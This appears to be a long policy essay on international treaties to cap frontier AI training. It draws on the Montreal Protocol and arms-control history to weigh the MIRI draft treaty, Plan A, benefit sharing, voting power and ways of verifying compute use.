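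Governments also agree less about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, and even that agreement was not enough. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until those powers share an understanding of what would be stable.

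The MIRI draft avoids the worst of the NPT's inequality because it would hold the United States and China to the same limit on new training runs as every other country. Other countries could still complain about who makes the decisions. Scher and colleagues would have an executive council run the treaty, starting with only two members, the United States and China. They argue that this reflects where power lies and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Those are practical advantages, especially for a cap that may need frequent changes, but a country outside the council would be agreeing in advance to rules that two foreign governments could rewrite. The NPT did not require that of any country.

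## What terms would make an AI cap tolerable?

An AI cap would set back different groups in different ways. The leading country would give up an advantage it had spent heavily to build, while the country behind it might never catch up. Most other countries have no frontier developers to restrain, but they would lose any benefits that more capable AI might have brought them. Companies and investors would lose revenue they were counting on. Treaty drafters have offered something to all of these groups, but most of the offers make the cap somewhat less safe.

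Negotiators have solved a similar problem before. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, put strict limits on profitable industries, and every member of the United Nations has joined it.

### How the Montreal Protocol won countries over

The treaty covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. At first, rich countries promised only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to stop altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

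Poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kg of these chemicals per person were allowed ten more years to comply. India and China still stayed out, since they expected to need cheap refrigeration and had done little of the damage. They joined after rich countries agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. The fund has since committed more than $4 billion. Seven donor countries and seven recipients sit on the committee that runs it.

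The parties also allowed exemptions for essential uses. A government had to show that a use was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no practical alternative. Asthma inhalers qualified for years. A looser exemption covered methyl bromide, a pesticide that rich countries had agreed to give up by 2005. That year the United States got permission to use more than a third of its original amount, mostly because farmers said they had nothing as good.

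Parties to the treaty stopped buying CFCs from countries outside it in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. The parties can also tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers without asking every parliament to ratify the change. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The result binds all parties, including those that voted against it.

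### Why countries kept to it

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, explains the Montreal Protocol's success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). No world government exists to make countries keep their promises, so Barrett looks for treaties that are self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In his earlier models, a self-enforcing treaty attracts many members only when it achieves little more than those countries would have achieved on their own.

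The Montreal Protocol avoided this result partly because its limits were worth far more than they cost. An American government estimate from the late 1980s put the cost to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefit, mainly from preventing skin cancers, at about $3.6 trillion. Had the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, therefore had good reason to comply whatever other countries did.

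For countries with less to gain, Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade measures, which made joining more attractive as more countries joined. Suppose that complying costs a country 3 (the numbers are invented), that losing its trade with every other country would cost it 10, and that a share s of that trade is with members. If a fund pays it f for complying, it gains by joining when

10 × s + f > 3.

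Without a fund, a country should join once members account for more than 30% of its trade. If the fund pays 2, it should join at 10%. The negotiators also protected the first countries to join by making the treaty take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

An AI treaty could use the same mechanism on most of the world. Scher and colleagues say the parties could withhold hardware from non-parties and stop them from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. A country with no frontier developer would give up little by joining and lose a great deal by staying out. The threat is also believable because the parties would be keeping dangerous hardware away from countries they couldn't inspect.

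But the mechanism is weak against the United States and China, whose membership matters most. Together they could shut out almost any other country, but if one left, the other would have far less to threaten it with. Neither has the advantage the United States had with CFCs, because stopping alone would gain it only a little time before a rival caught up.

### CFCs had substitutes

The usual objection to the comparison is that industry could replace CFCs at modest cost and still supply people with refrigerators and computers. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only a small share of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the replacements. It supported international limits from 1986. Some electronics companies that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs found that they could use water instead, or skip the cleaning.

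Under an AI cap, frontier developers couldn't switch to a harmless product that did the same thing. Their customers would be better off because they could keep using existing models, which many have barely started to use. In an interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that even if capabilities were frozen at today's level, AI would transform the world over 20 years as much as the internet did. If he is right, existing models are a fair substitute for more advanced ones for the next few years. They would seem less adequate over time, especially to anyone with a disease that better AI might have cured.

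Even cheap substitutes didn't prevent cheating. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, had risen by about 25% since 2012, although every country should have stopped producing it by 2010. When an environmental group contacted Chinese foam makers, 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Scientists then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase, perhaps more, to eastern China. Years earlier, the Multilateral Fund had agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories.

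The Chinese government inspected foam makers, shut down illegal production and prosecuted some offenders. By 2019 global emissions had returned to their earlier level. Nobody had to impose trade sanctions, probably because the culprits were small firms whose activities did not serve China's national interests. The delay was long, but the few extra years of emissions set back the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. A few years of unnoticed training, however, could be enough to build the system an AI treaty was meant to prevent.

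### The leader and the follower

Two rivals could accept the same ceiling, or the leader could insist on a higher one to preserve its lead. The second arrangement would resemble the 5:5:3 naval ratio, which Japan resented for holding it to 60% of the American limit, but the terms would be worse for the follower. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a six-month lead is equivalent to having about four times as much effective compute. Preserving an American lead of that size would require China to accept a limit about a quarter of the American one.

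The danger depends on the largest training run the treaty permits, so a ratio between the American and Chinese limits doesn't make anyone safer. If negotiators set the American limit at a safe level, China's lower limit adds little protection and gives China a reason to cheat. If they set China's limit at the safe level, the treaty would let the United States do a training run four times larger.

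The MIRI draft sets the same ceiling for the United States and China, but it doesn't treat them quite equally. An American company that trained a model with 5×10^26 FLOP before the treaty could keep selling it, but a Chinese company a few months behind could never train an equal one, because the draft bans new runs above 10^24 FLOP. So the treaty would stop America from extending its lead but leave China with weaker models. The United States could reduce China's disadvantage by selling it access to existing American models on the same terms as everyone else. This wouldn't create a new frontier model, though a customer could use the models' answers to help train a smaller one.

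Plan A would let the follower catch up. Astral Codex Ten describes a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together, at the same rate. Developers would also publish almost everything about how they train their models. Kokotajlo expects other companies and countries to reach the frontier as a result, and sees this as a benefit because no single company or president would control the best AI.

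He uses the same fear to persuade Americans to accept the deal. He tells Rodriguez and Cox that nuclear weapons are of little use to a president who wants to become a dictator, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics. Americans who worry about that might give up a national lead to prevent anyone at home from holding such power. It is less clear why a president, or a company that expected to win, would give it up.

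Letting the follower catch up also makes the treaty harder to keep. In Gan's game, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up too quickly for any agreement to work at the monitoring price he assumes. A treaty that treats China more fairly may therefore need cheaper or better inspection to last.

### What companies could still do

The MIRI draft would leave data centres in private hands, and large ones could stay where they were. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If the American government did seize chips, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation. Scher and colleagues also mention that connecting the chips with slow cables would be a cheap way to allow inference but not training. That would stop working if distributed training improved enough.

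The draft treaty's technical body could grant exceptions to the ban for uses such as medicine, and could presume in favour of smaller training runs that would otherwise need case-by-case approval. These concessions resemble the Montreal Protocol's essential-use exemptions, but the test is looser: an applicant would have to persuade the body's director that the work was safe, whereas the Protocol requires that society need the use and have no alternative. The Protocol's experience with methyl bromide suggests that industries will press hard for exemptions and keep them for as long as they can. An AI exemption should therefore expire unless the applicant makes the case again, particularly since new methods could make a previously harmless medical model dangerous.

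People whose work became illegal would need other work. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Paying the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies a hypothetical salary of $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion annually. The governments concerned could afford this, and it would make job offers from a secret programme less tempting. Investors would be much harder to satisfy, because the value of their shares depends on profits from models that nobody has built. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on financial markets, but don't propose to compensate shareholders for losing those expected profits.

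A milder limit would do less damage to company revenue. One measure Kokotajlo favours as an early step would reserve, for example, 80% of a company's compute for serving customers and leave 20% for research. The company could keep expanding its business, but if its total compute doubled, so would the compute it could use to develop the next model.

### Access for everyone else

Countries without frontier developers often care less about where a cap is set than about who gets to use the AI it allows. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that India and many countries in the Global South focus on access to frontier models and the terms of that access. Brazil has about 1% of the world's data centres and 0.2% of its computing power, according to Digital Watch's workshop record, *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for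 AI*. Panellists at the workshop debated whether countries need their own hardware or could manage with remote access.

Remote access keeps chips in a few places that inspectors can watch, but customers know the supplier can cut them off in a dispute. Local data centres give a country more independence, but they also give inspectors more sites to visit and leave more governments with the hardware needed to break out of the cap.

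Scher and colleagues would allow chip sales between parties by default, but sales of the machines that make chips would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave. A country that withdrew would also have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters during a 12-month notice period. If the parties could enforce it, this rule would close the loophole that North Korea used in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would also make joining less attractive to governments that wanted a chip industry for independence.

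Sharing AI's benefits could win political support as well as relieve poverty. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, lists cooperation on AI governance as one motive for sharing, alongside economic growth and countries' wish to control their own technology. GovAI also warns that without deliberate effort, the benefits may be slow to reach developing countries. These countries could reasonably argue that they stand to gain little from the present race, so a cap with guaranteed access might leave them better off.

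The Montreal Protocol's help with compliance costs would be difficult to copy. Accountants can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody can say what Kenya would lose if better AI arrived in 2045 instead of 2030. A fund could pay for specific things, such as inspection equipment, moving chips or a yearly allowance of computing time, but it couldn't settle claims about lost growth. Applying the cap to poorer countries ten years later would be worse, since developers could move their largest training runs to those countries in the meantime.

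### Growth during a slowdown

Plan A tries to make the cap tolerable by making everyone rich. In the scenario, existing companies keep developing AI in monitored data centres and offer it to the whole world. Capability rises until the mid-2030s, when the parties pause at about the level of the best human experts. According to Rodriguez and Cox, annual economic growth reaches about 85% by 2032–33. Countries then limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading the allowances.

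The parties cap growth partly to protect the balance of power between them. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be nine times as large relative to the Chinese one as it was at the start, and the United States could overpower its rival without breaking any limit on AI. For the same reason, they confine AI-driven industry to special zones that they all monitor.

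In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. A "citizen's dividend", a payment tied to the amount of compute, starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, adjusted for steep falls in prices. Other countries get data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. Kokotajlo expects people to be materially comfortable but calls the social change "bewildering and scary". Some voters might find the loss of nearly all jobs harder to tolerate than a strict cap.

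Growth on this scale also makes a collapse of the treaty more dangerous. Kokotajlo says that countries that went back to racing might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped. Plan A therefore has them destroy the data centres built since the deal if the deal breaks down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that they would, because a country that had kept its word would have to accept losing its own data centres as well as the cheat's, and might prefer to keep them and race.

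Critics disagree about whether the plan demands too much or allows too much. The loudest objection in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so nobody should sacrifice much to delay it. Séb Krier, a policy researcher, says the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the exact opposite is true. Semafor says the plan includes more than enough acceleration for unprecedented growth, but compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. On the other side, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants the world to have as little compute as possible, because he thinks more would mainly help the developers he fears.

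The wealth that Plan A promises does little to persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is near. If AI can't produce growth of 85% a year, countries will have borne the burdens of the cap without getting the $1.6 million dividend. A government that expects ordinary progress would want smaller benefits that it could count on, such as secure access to existing models.

### Who gets to decide

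Even with access and money, other parties would have little power over the treaty under the MIRI draft. The United States and China, which make up the Executive Council, could amend it by agreement between themselves. Other parties could suggest changes, which the Council would be free to ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. The Council might invite some of them to join its discussions without a vote. In return, the Council's members would pay the whole regular budget.

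The inequality would affect everyday work. A French university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and the technical body would pass what it learned about the project to both governments. The American and Chinese governments could each block a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected secret site) on their own territory, but France could not, because the Council approves these inspections only by consensus. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would probably not even be a party. Scher and colleagues hope that it would declare itself bound by the treaty's principles, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then be accepting limits on its most important industry from a body on which it had no seat and China had a veto.

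Scher and colleagues leave the Council's final membership to negotiation, so it could have more than two members. They expect militarily and economically powerful countries to join the treaty only if it suits their interests. Each new member would gain a veto, which would make the Council fairer but slower to lower the cap. In Plan A, too, other countries are what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Scott Alexander describes including them as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that there is little reason to expect wise decisions from a body that weighs countries by their bargaining power.

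Countries with no vote might refuse better inspections, as Brazil did over nuclear safeguards, or tolerate companies that broke the rules. Some might build a rival AI project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" pool their training and research to reach and perhaps pass the frontier, partly to gain more influence in world affairs. A cap that gave these countries no say would strengthen the argument for such a project.

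Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint AI project in which members would get votes in proportion to their investment, and countries outside it that behaved well would get shares of the returns. Poor countries could share in the returns but would still have almost no vote. The Montreal Protocol's double majority would suit them better, because richer and poorer countries could each block a change but neither group could impose one on the other.

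The main argument against copying the Montreal Protocol's process for changing limits is that it is too slow. Changes take effect six months after the official notice. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a fixed AI cap would loosen by a factor of about 1.7 in that time. The MIRI draft lets the technical body's director change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. The parties could let an emergency reduction stand until they had all voted on it. The United States and China would probably still each keep a veto over permanent changes, because neither is likely to let other countries outvote it on something it considers vital to its security. The other countries could still gain the power to block a change that the two had agreed on.

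## How could compliance be checked, and how much inspection would states accept?

Even if the United States and China agreed on limits and voting, each would want evidence that the other wasn't secretly training a forbidden model. Each would also worry about what foreign inspectors might learn while collecting that evidence. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep a treaty, has to address both concerns.

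### Finding the chips that already exist

Inspectors could start counting chips now, using a low-tech method described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study for MIRI. Each country declares its data centres, and foreign inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. This establishes where the declared chips are, but not what they are being used for. Inspectors need access to the buildings, but not to any code.

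To find any undeclared chips, investigators would compare the inspectors' count with the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and their customers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide. The two countries would then move nearly all the chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could enter.

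As a worst case, Plan A assumes that a government deliberately hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a programme would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself fast enough to give its owner a decisive lead. Plan A is meant to be complete before then. The hidden programme would also fall behind the legal data centres, which keep growing while its chips wear out.

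The same gap would be far more serious under the MIRI draft. Suppose a country owned the equivalent of two million H100s (an invented figure) and hid 1.5% of them. Those 30,000 chips, used efficiently together, would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than ten hours. Plan A can tolerate a small hidden stock because its legal programmes would be much larger, whereas the MIRI draft is meant to keep everyone below a fixed limit.

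### Tracking new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Inspectors could count the chips leaving each factory and follow them to registered buyers. This needs no new technology and reveals little beyond who is buying how many chips. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the United States introduced some rules of this kind in January 2026, including checks on chipmakers' customers and on those customers' customers.

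Many AI chips are smuggled past existing export controls. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. CNAS also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though that figure is probably unreliable. But these controls are American rules that the Chinese government has no wish to enforce. A treaty would give both governments a reason to look for smugglers, though either might still ignore those working on its behalf.

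Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km away, and several servers together can narrow down the area. Inspectors wouldn't have to visit, and the owner might reveal only the chip's general location. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart caution that this key would need much better protection against a government determined to extract it.

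Bills introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025 would require location checks on exported chips, according to Fudan University's account of American chip controls. The Spokesman-Review reported on American interest in such checks that August, shortly after Nvidia had denied that its chips contained "backdoors". China is unlikely to trust a tracking device that only Americans have designed and tested, so a treaty version would probably have to be open to engineers from both countries.

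### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can't tell just by looking at the chips in a registered data centre whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small sites, and that the treaty must cover secret work by armies and spy agencies.

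One approach is to account for every hour that the chips run. By the MIRI draft's figures, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 288,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available each month, so inspectors would have to confirm that at least 96% of them were put to harmless uses to rule out a forbidden run that month. With 100,000 chips, they would have to confirm 99.6%. They would also have to make sure that small numbers of unexplained hours didn't add up to a forbidden run over several months.

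Measurements of power, heat and network traffic would help check compliance. *Article VII* of the MIRI draft provides for these, along with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and devices on the chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would expose a state trying to disguise its training.

Inspectors could instead make training impractical by slowing the connections between chips, which would require access to the cables but not to the code. During training, chips must repeatedly exchange updates to the whole model, whereas a user's question and the answer are usually short pieces of text. At one byte per parameter, one update to a trillion-parameter model is about a terabyte. If a group of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second (an illustrative limit), text would pass easily but the update would take about 28 hours.

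MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which interconnect limits separated training from inference. It also notes a 2026 prototype by Amodo that restricts the connections of individual trays of chips. Advances in distributed training would weaken the limits, and they would be awkward for video services, which send far more data than text services do. Periodically wiping the chips' memory would make it harder still to build up a new model. In an initial test, though, Amodo reportedly needed about a day to wipe one rack and left a lot of memory untouched.

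None of this shows exactly what a data centre computed. To establish this, Harack and colleagues suggest installing special verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that rival governments have inspected and trust. The hardware would record the work, and inspectors would pick parts of the record at random. The operator would send the underlying data to the joint centre, where computers would repeat the work and check that it matches the record and complies with the treaty. Only the result of the check would leave the joint centre, so the inspectors would never see the model or the customers' data.

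Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose making the record with devices on every cable into or out of a group of chips. The devices compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator keeps the data and the inspectors keep the fingerprints. If the inspectors later ask to check part of the traffic, the operator can't substitute harmless data, because its fingerprint wouldn't match.

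Random checks can be effective even when few records are false. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,000 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since the chance of missing them all is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The equipment might be cheap. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that monitoring the cables at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its initial cost. Monitoring the much heavier traffic inside would be harder.

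Experts disagree about how soon verification systems could be ready. Astral Codex Ten says one to two years for Plan A's version. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for devices built into chips that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, offers his design as a working draft and asks other specialists to find mistakes in it. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but that states could verify many agreements very soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often substitute for devices that don't exist yet. A treaty that starts sooner will therefore need more intrusive inspections.

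### Secret sites and secret research

A government can open every data centre it has declared to inspectors and still not prove that it has no others. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared chips from their system. Other countries would depend mainly on spies and national technical means (their own remote monitoring) to find them.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for heat in satellite images and for unexplained patterns in electricity use, customs records and large payments. Intelligence agencies already do all of this without the other state's permission. These methods work best against large sites. A hundred thousand H100s, with their cooling, draw roughly as much power as 100,000 American homes, but 16 H100s draw only as much as a small business. Wasil and colleagues accept that a government could disguise a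 data centre or divide the work among smaller ones.

People are harder to disguise, and some may report what they know. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe how three whistleblowers exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016 and $83 million in awards. If 100 people knew about a secret AI programme and each had a 1-in-2,000 chance of reporting it in any month, inspectors would receive an average of 0.05 tips a month, more than the 0.032 discoveries that deter cheating in Gan's main example. A government could greatly lower those odds by choosing loyal staff and threatening them, so a treaty might also require regular private interviews with researchers.

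Interviews with researchers are possible today and might be the only way to find forbidden research that uses few chips. They are also intrusive, because researchers could reveal legitimate secrets as well as violations. For research done by AI systems, Scher and Thiergart suggest designing the systems to refuse to break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current AI with a few years' work, but might be extremely difficult for more capable systems.

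### What inspections give away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that the need for monitoring often prevents arms limits that would save both sides money. The openness that proves a country is keeping an agreement also shows its rival where it is weak. An agreement is possible only if the country can safely allow enough openness to satisfy its rival, and often it can't, so both sides go on arming.

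One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors had to investigate the organisations that both hid Iraq's weapons and protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those organisations, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of them.

Like counting battleships in the 1920s, counting large data centres reveals little, since satellites can already see most of them. Their code, models, user data and physical weak points are much more sensitive. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading American data centres for months or let spies steal their models. An inspector with a floor plan could make such an attack easier.

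Intelligence agencies would object most strongly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reports a secret request for advanced chips. At 2025 prices, $9 billion would have bought nearly 290,000 H100s, enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit in about an hour. A government could use these chips for forbidden training if a treaty exempted them, but covering them would let a rival inspect computers that hold the country's most sensitive secrets.

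Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors don't have to enter a military base to count chips. Checking limits on the connections between chips would also reveal little. Fingerprints and a joint data centre would allow much closer checks without showing inspectors the work itself, but only if both governments trusted the equipment. That would be difficult, because each would suspect the other of hiding a way to extract data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post about the same fingerprinting system, argues that inspectors would need the detail these closer checks provide, because totals such as training compute wouldn't be enough to rule out secret development.

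Similar technology could help a treaty that depends on safety tests. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes hardware that could certify that a model had passed a test without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) extends the idea to reports on the compute, data and methods used in training. Some recent chips can already keep a model secret from the test's owner and the test secret from the model's owner. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this protection probably wouldn't withstand every attack by a state.

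Plan A would be much more intrusive. According to Alexander, chips would eventually carry software that let either China or the United States shut them down at any time. Each country would then depend on its main rival's restraint to keep the AI in its hospitals and banks running. Governments that wouldn't let foreigners read their code may be even less willing to give a rival this power.

### Publishing the research

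Plan A's requirement to publish AI research would also help check compliance. Scientists worldwide, including those at rival companies, could look for dangerous methods and would be better able to recognise them than a few inspectors. Inspections would also have fewer secrets to expose, which would ease the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises much of the plan but supports making public how AI systems are trained.

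Publishing these papers would also help secret programmes. A government that hid 1.5% of its chips would get the world's best published methods for free, while American companies would give up valuable ideas and much of their lead.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would instead keep advanced research secret from the public and place American and Chinese officials permanently in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, and either could use it in secret. That objection also applies to publishing the research. Observers and open papers reveal what happens in known laboratories, but they can also help secret ones. A treaty that banned the most dangerous research, as MIRI proposes, would avoid spreading it but would have to rely more on interviews and informants.

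### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop civilian medicines. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they began to understand the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Tens of thousands of people had worked in the programme, so even a large violation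 may stay hidden for years if a treaty relies on insiders to reveal it.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on an inspection plan, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that visits wouldn't catch cheats and would put its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the plan offered too little openness to prove compliance, yet still more than American security allowed.

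Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) declare their weapons and the factories that handle certain chemicals, and international inspectors check the declarations. The inspectors have visited ordinary chemical plants thousands of times. The American chemical industry supported the convention after helping to work out how inspectors could do this without learning trade secrets. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and had destroyed them all under inspection by July 2023.

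Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, at short notice. The host may cover equipment and remove sensitive papers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a country that accused another and found nothing would look foolish. Although the convention is one of the most intrusive arms treaties ever signed, Congress passed a law that lets the American president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

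Inspections did not stop all cheating. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. The two conventions' results also differ for other reasons: by the 1990s many governments saw little use for their chemical stockpiles and may have been glad to get rid of them. Still, states destroyed 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the biological convention has no way to match or even measure such a result.

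Data centres are more like chemical plants than biological laboratories, because they are large, expensive and fairly easy to count. AI research is closer to biological research, where a small team can do dangerous work with ordinary equipment. Inspectors of an AI treaty could therefore hope to monitor large groups of chips as well as chemical inspectors monitor plants, but they could not hope for the same success with algorithms.

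### Would chip rules mean mass surveillance?

Critics have called Plan A's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, much as American drug factories and pharmacies do for medicines such as Xanax. Those rules annoy doctors and patients, but few people think they have created a police state. Phones and ordinary laptops don't contain the powerful chips that the plan covers, so people could buy them without a licence.

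Alexander admits the plan has some drawbacks. The chip industry would become one of the most heavily regulated in the United States. Governments might have to tax consumer electronics for a while if production grew enormously. After 2030, companies could no longer release the full parameters of new models for anyone to download and run, which he considers a real loss of freedom. He also worries that a less idealistic government might adopt this ban without the plan's requirement to publish research, and so concentrate power instead of spreading it.

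Alexander has a good answer to the claim that inspecting a few thousand buildings amounts to watching everyone, but it depends on dangerous training continuing to need special chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the same model would need 0.2–0.4% after three years. That is still many millions of devices, too many to use secretly, but the number would keep falling unless the treaty also slowed research.

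The comparison with Xanax doesn't cover the MIRI draft's restrictions on research. A repressive state could enforce those restrictions with informants, then use the same informants against its critics.

Checks on data centres raise a smaller privacy problem that Alexander doesn't discuss. Under Plan A, consumer AI services would keep no record of people's conversations, but operators must keep the original data for a time so that inspectors can compare it with a fingerprint. Making those checks within hours and then deleting the data would reduce the conflict, but would give inspectors less time to follow up a suspicion.

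## Can verification and trust be built in stages?

Few governments would let a rival's inspectors into their data centres as soon as talks began. Governments could start with confidence-building measures, modest steps such as hotlines and advance notifications that reduce suspicion without limiting anyone's capability. They could add limits and inspections later, roughly as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Those two countries took 24 years to get from a hotline to a treaty that let each inspect the other's missile bases.

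### From a hotline to missile inspections

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to send, decode and translate. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. The hotline was useful to each side even if the other had the worst intentions, and it did not require either to limit its weapons or reveal its secrets.

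The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits in 1972, through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Soviet Union had long refused foreign inspectors, whom it regarded as spies, but by then both countries could count missile silos and submarines by satellite. One agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Another, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against missiles to two sites per country. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, and a joint commission met to discuss complaints. Satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreements didn't cap warheads. Both countries went on fitting more of them to each missile.

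In Stockholm in September 1986, 35 countries agreed to announce large military exercises in advance and to admit inspectors whom the host could not refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the next summer. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 extended inspections from exercises to weapons. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all 2,692 of their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They exchanged lists of sites, visited them at short notice and stationed inspectors permanently outside one missile plant in each country.

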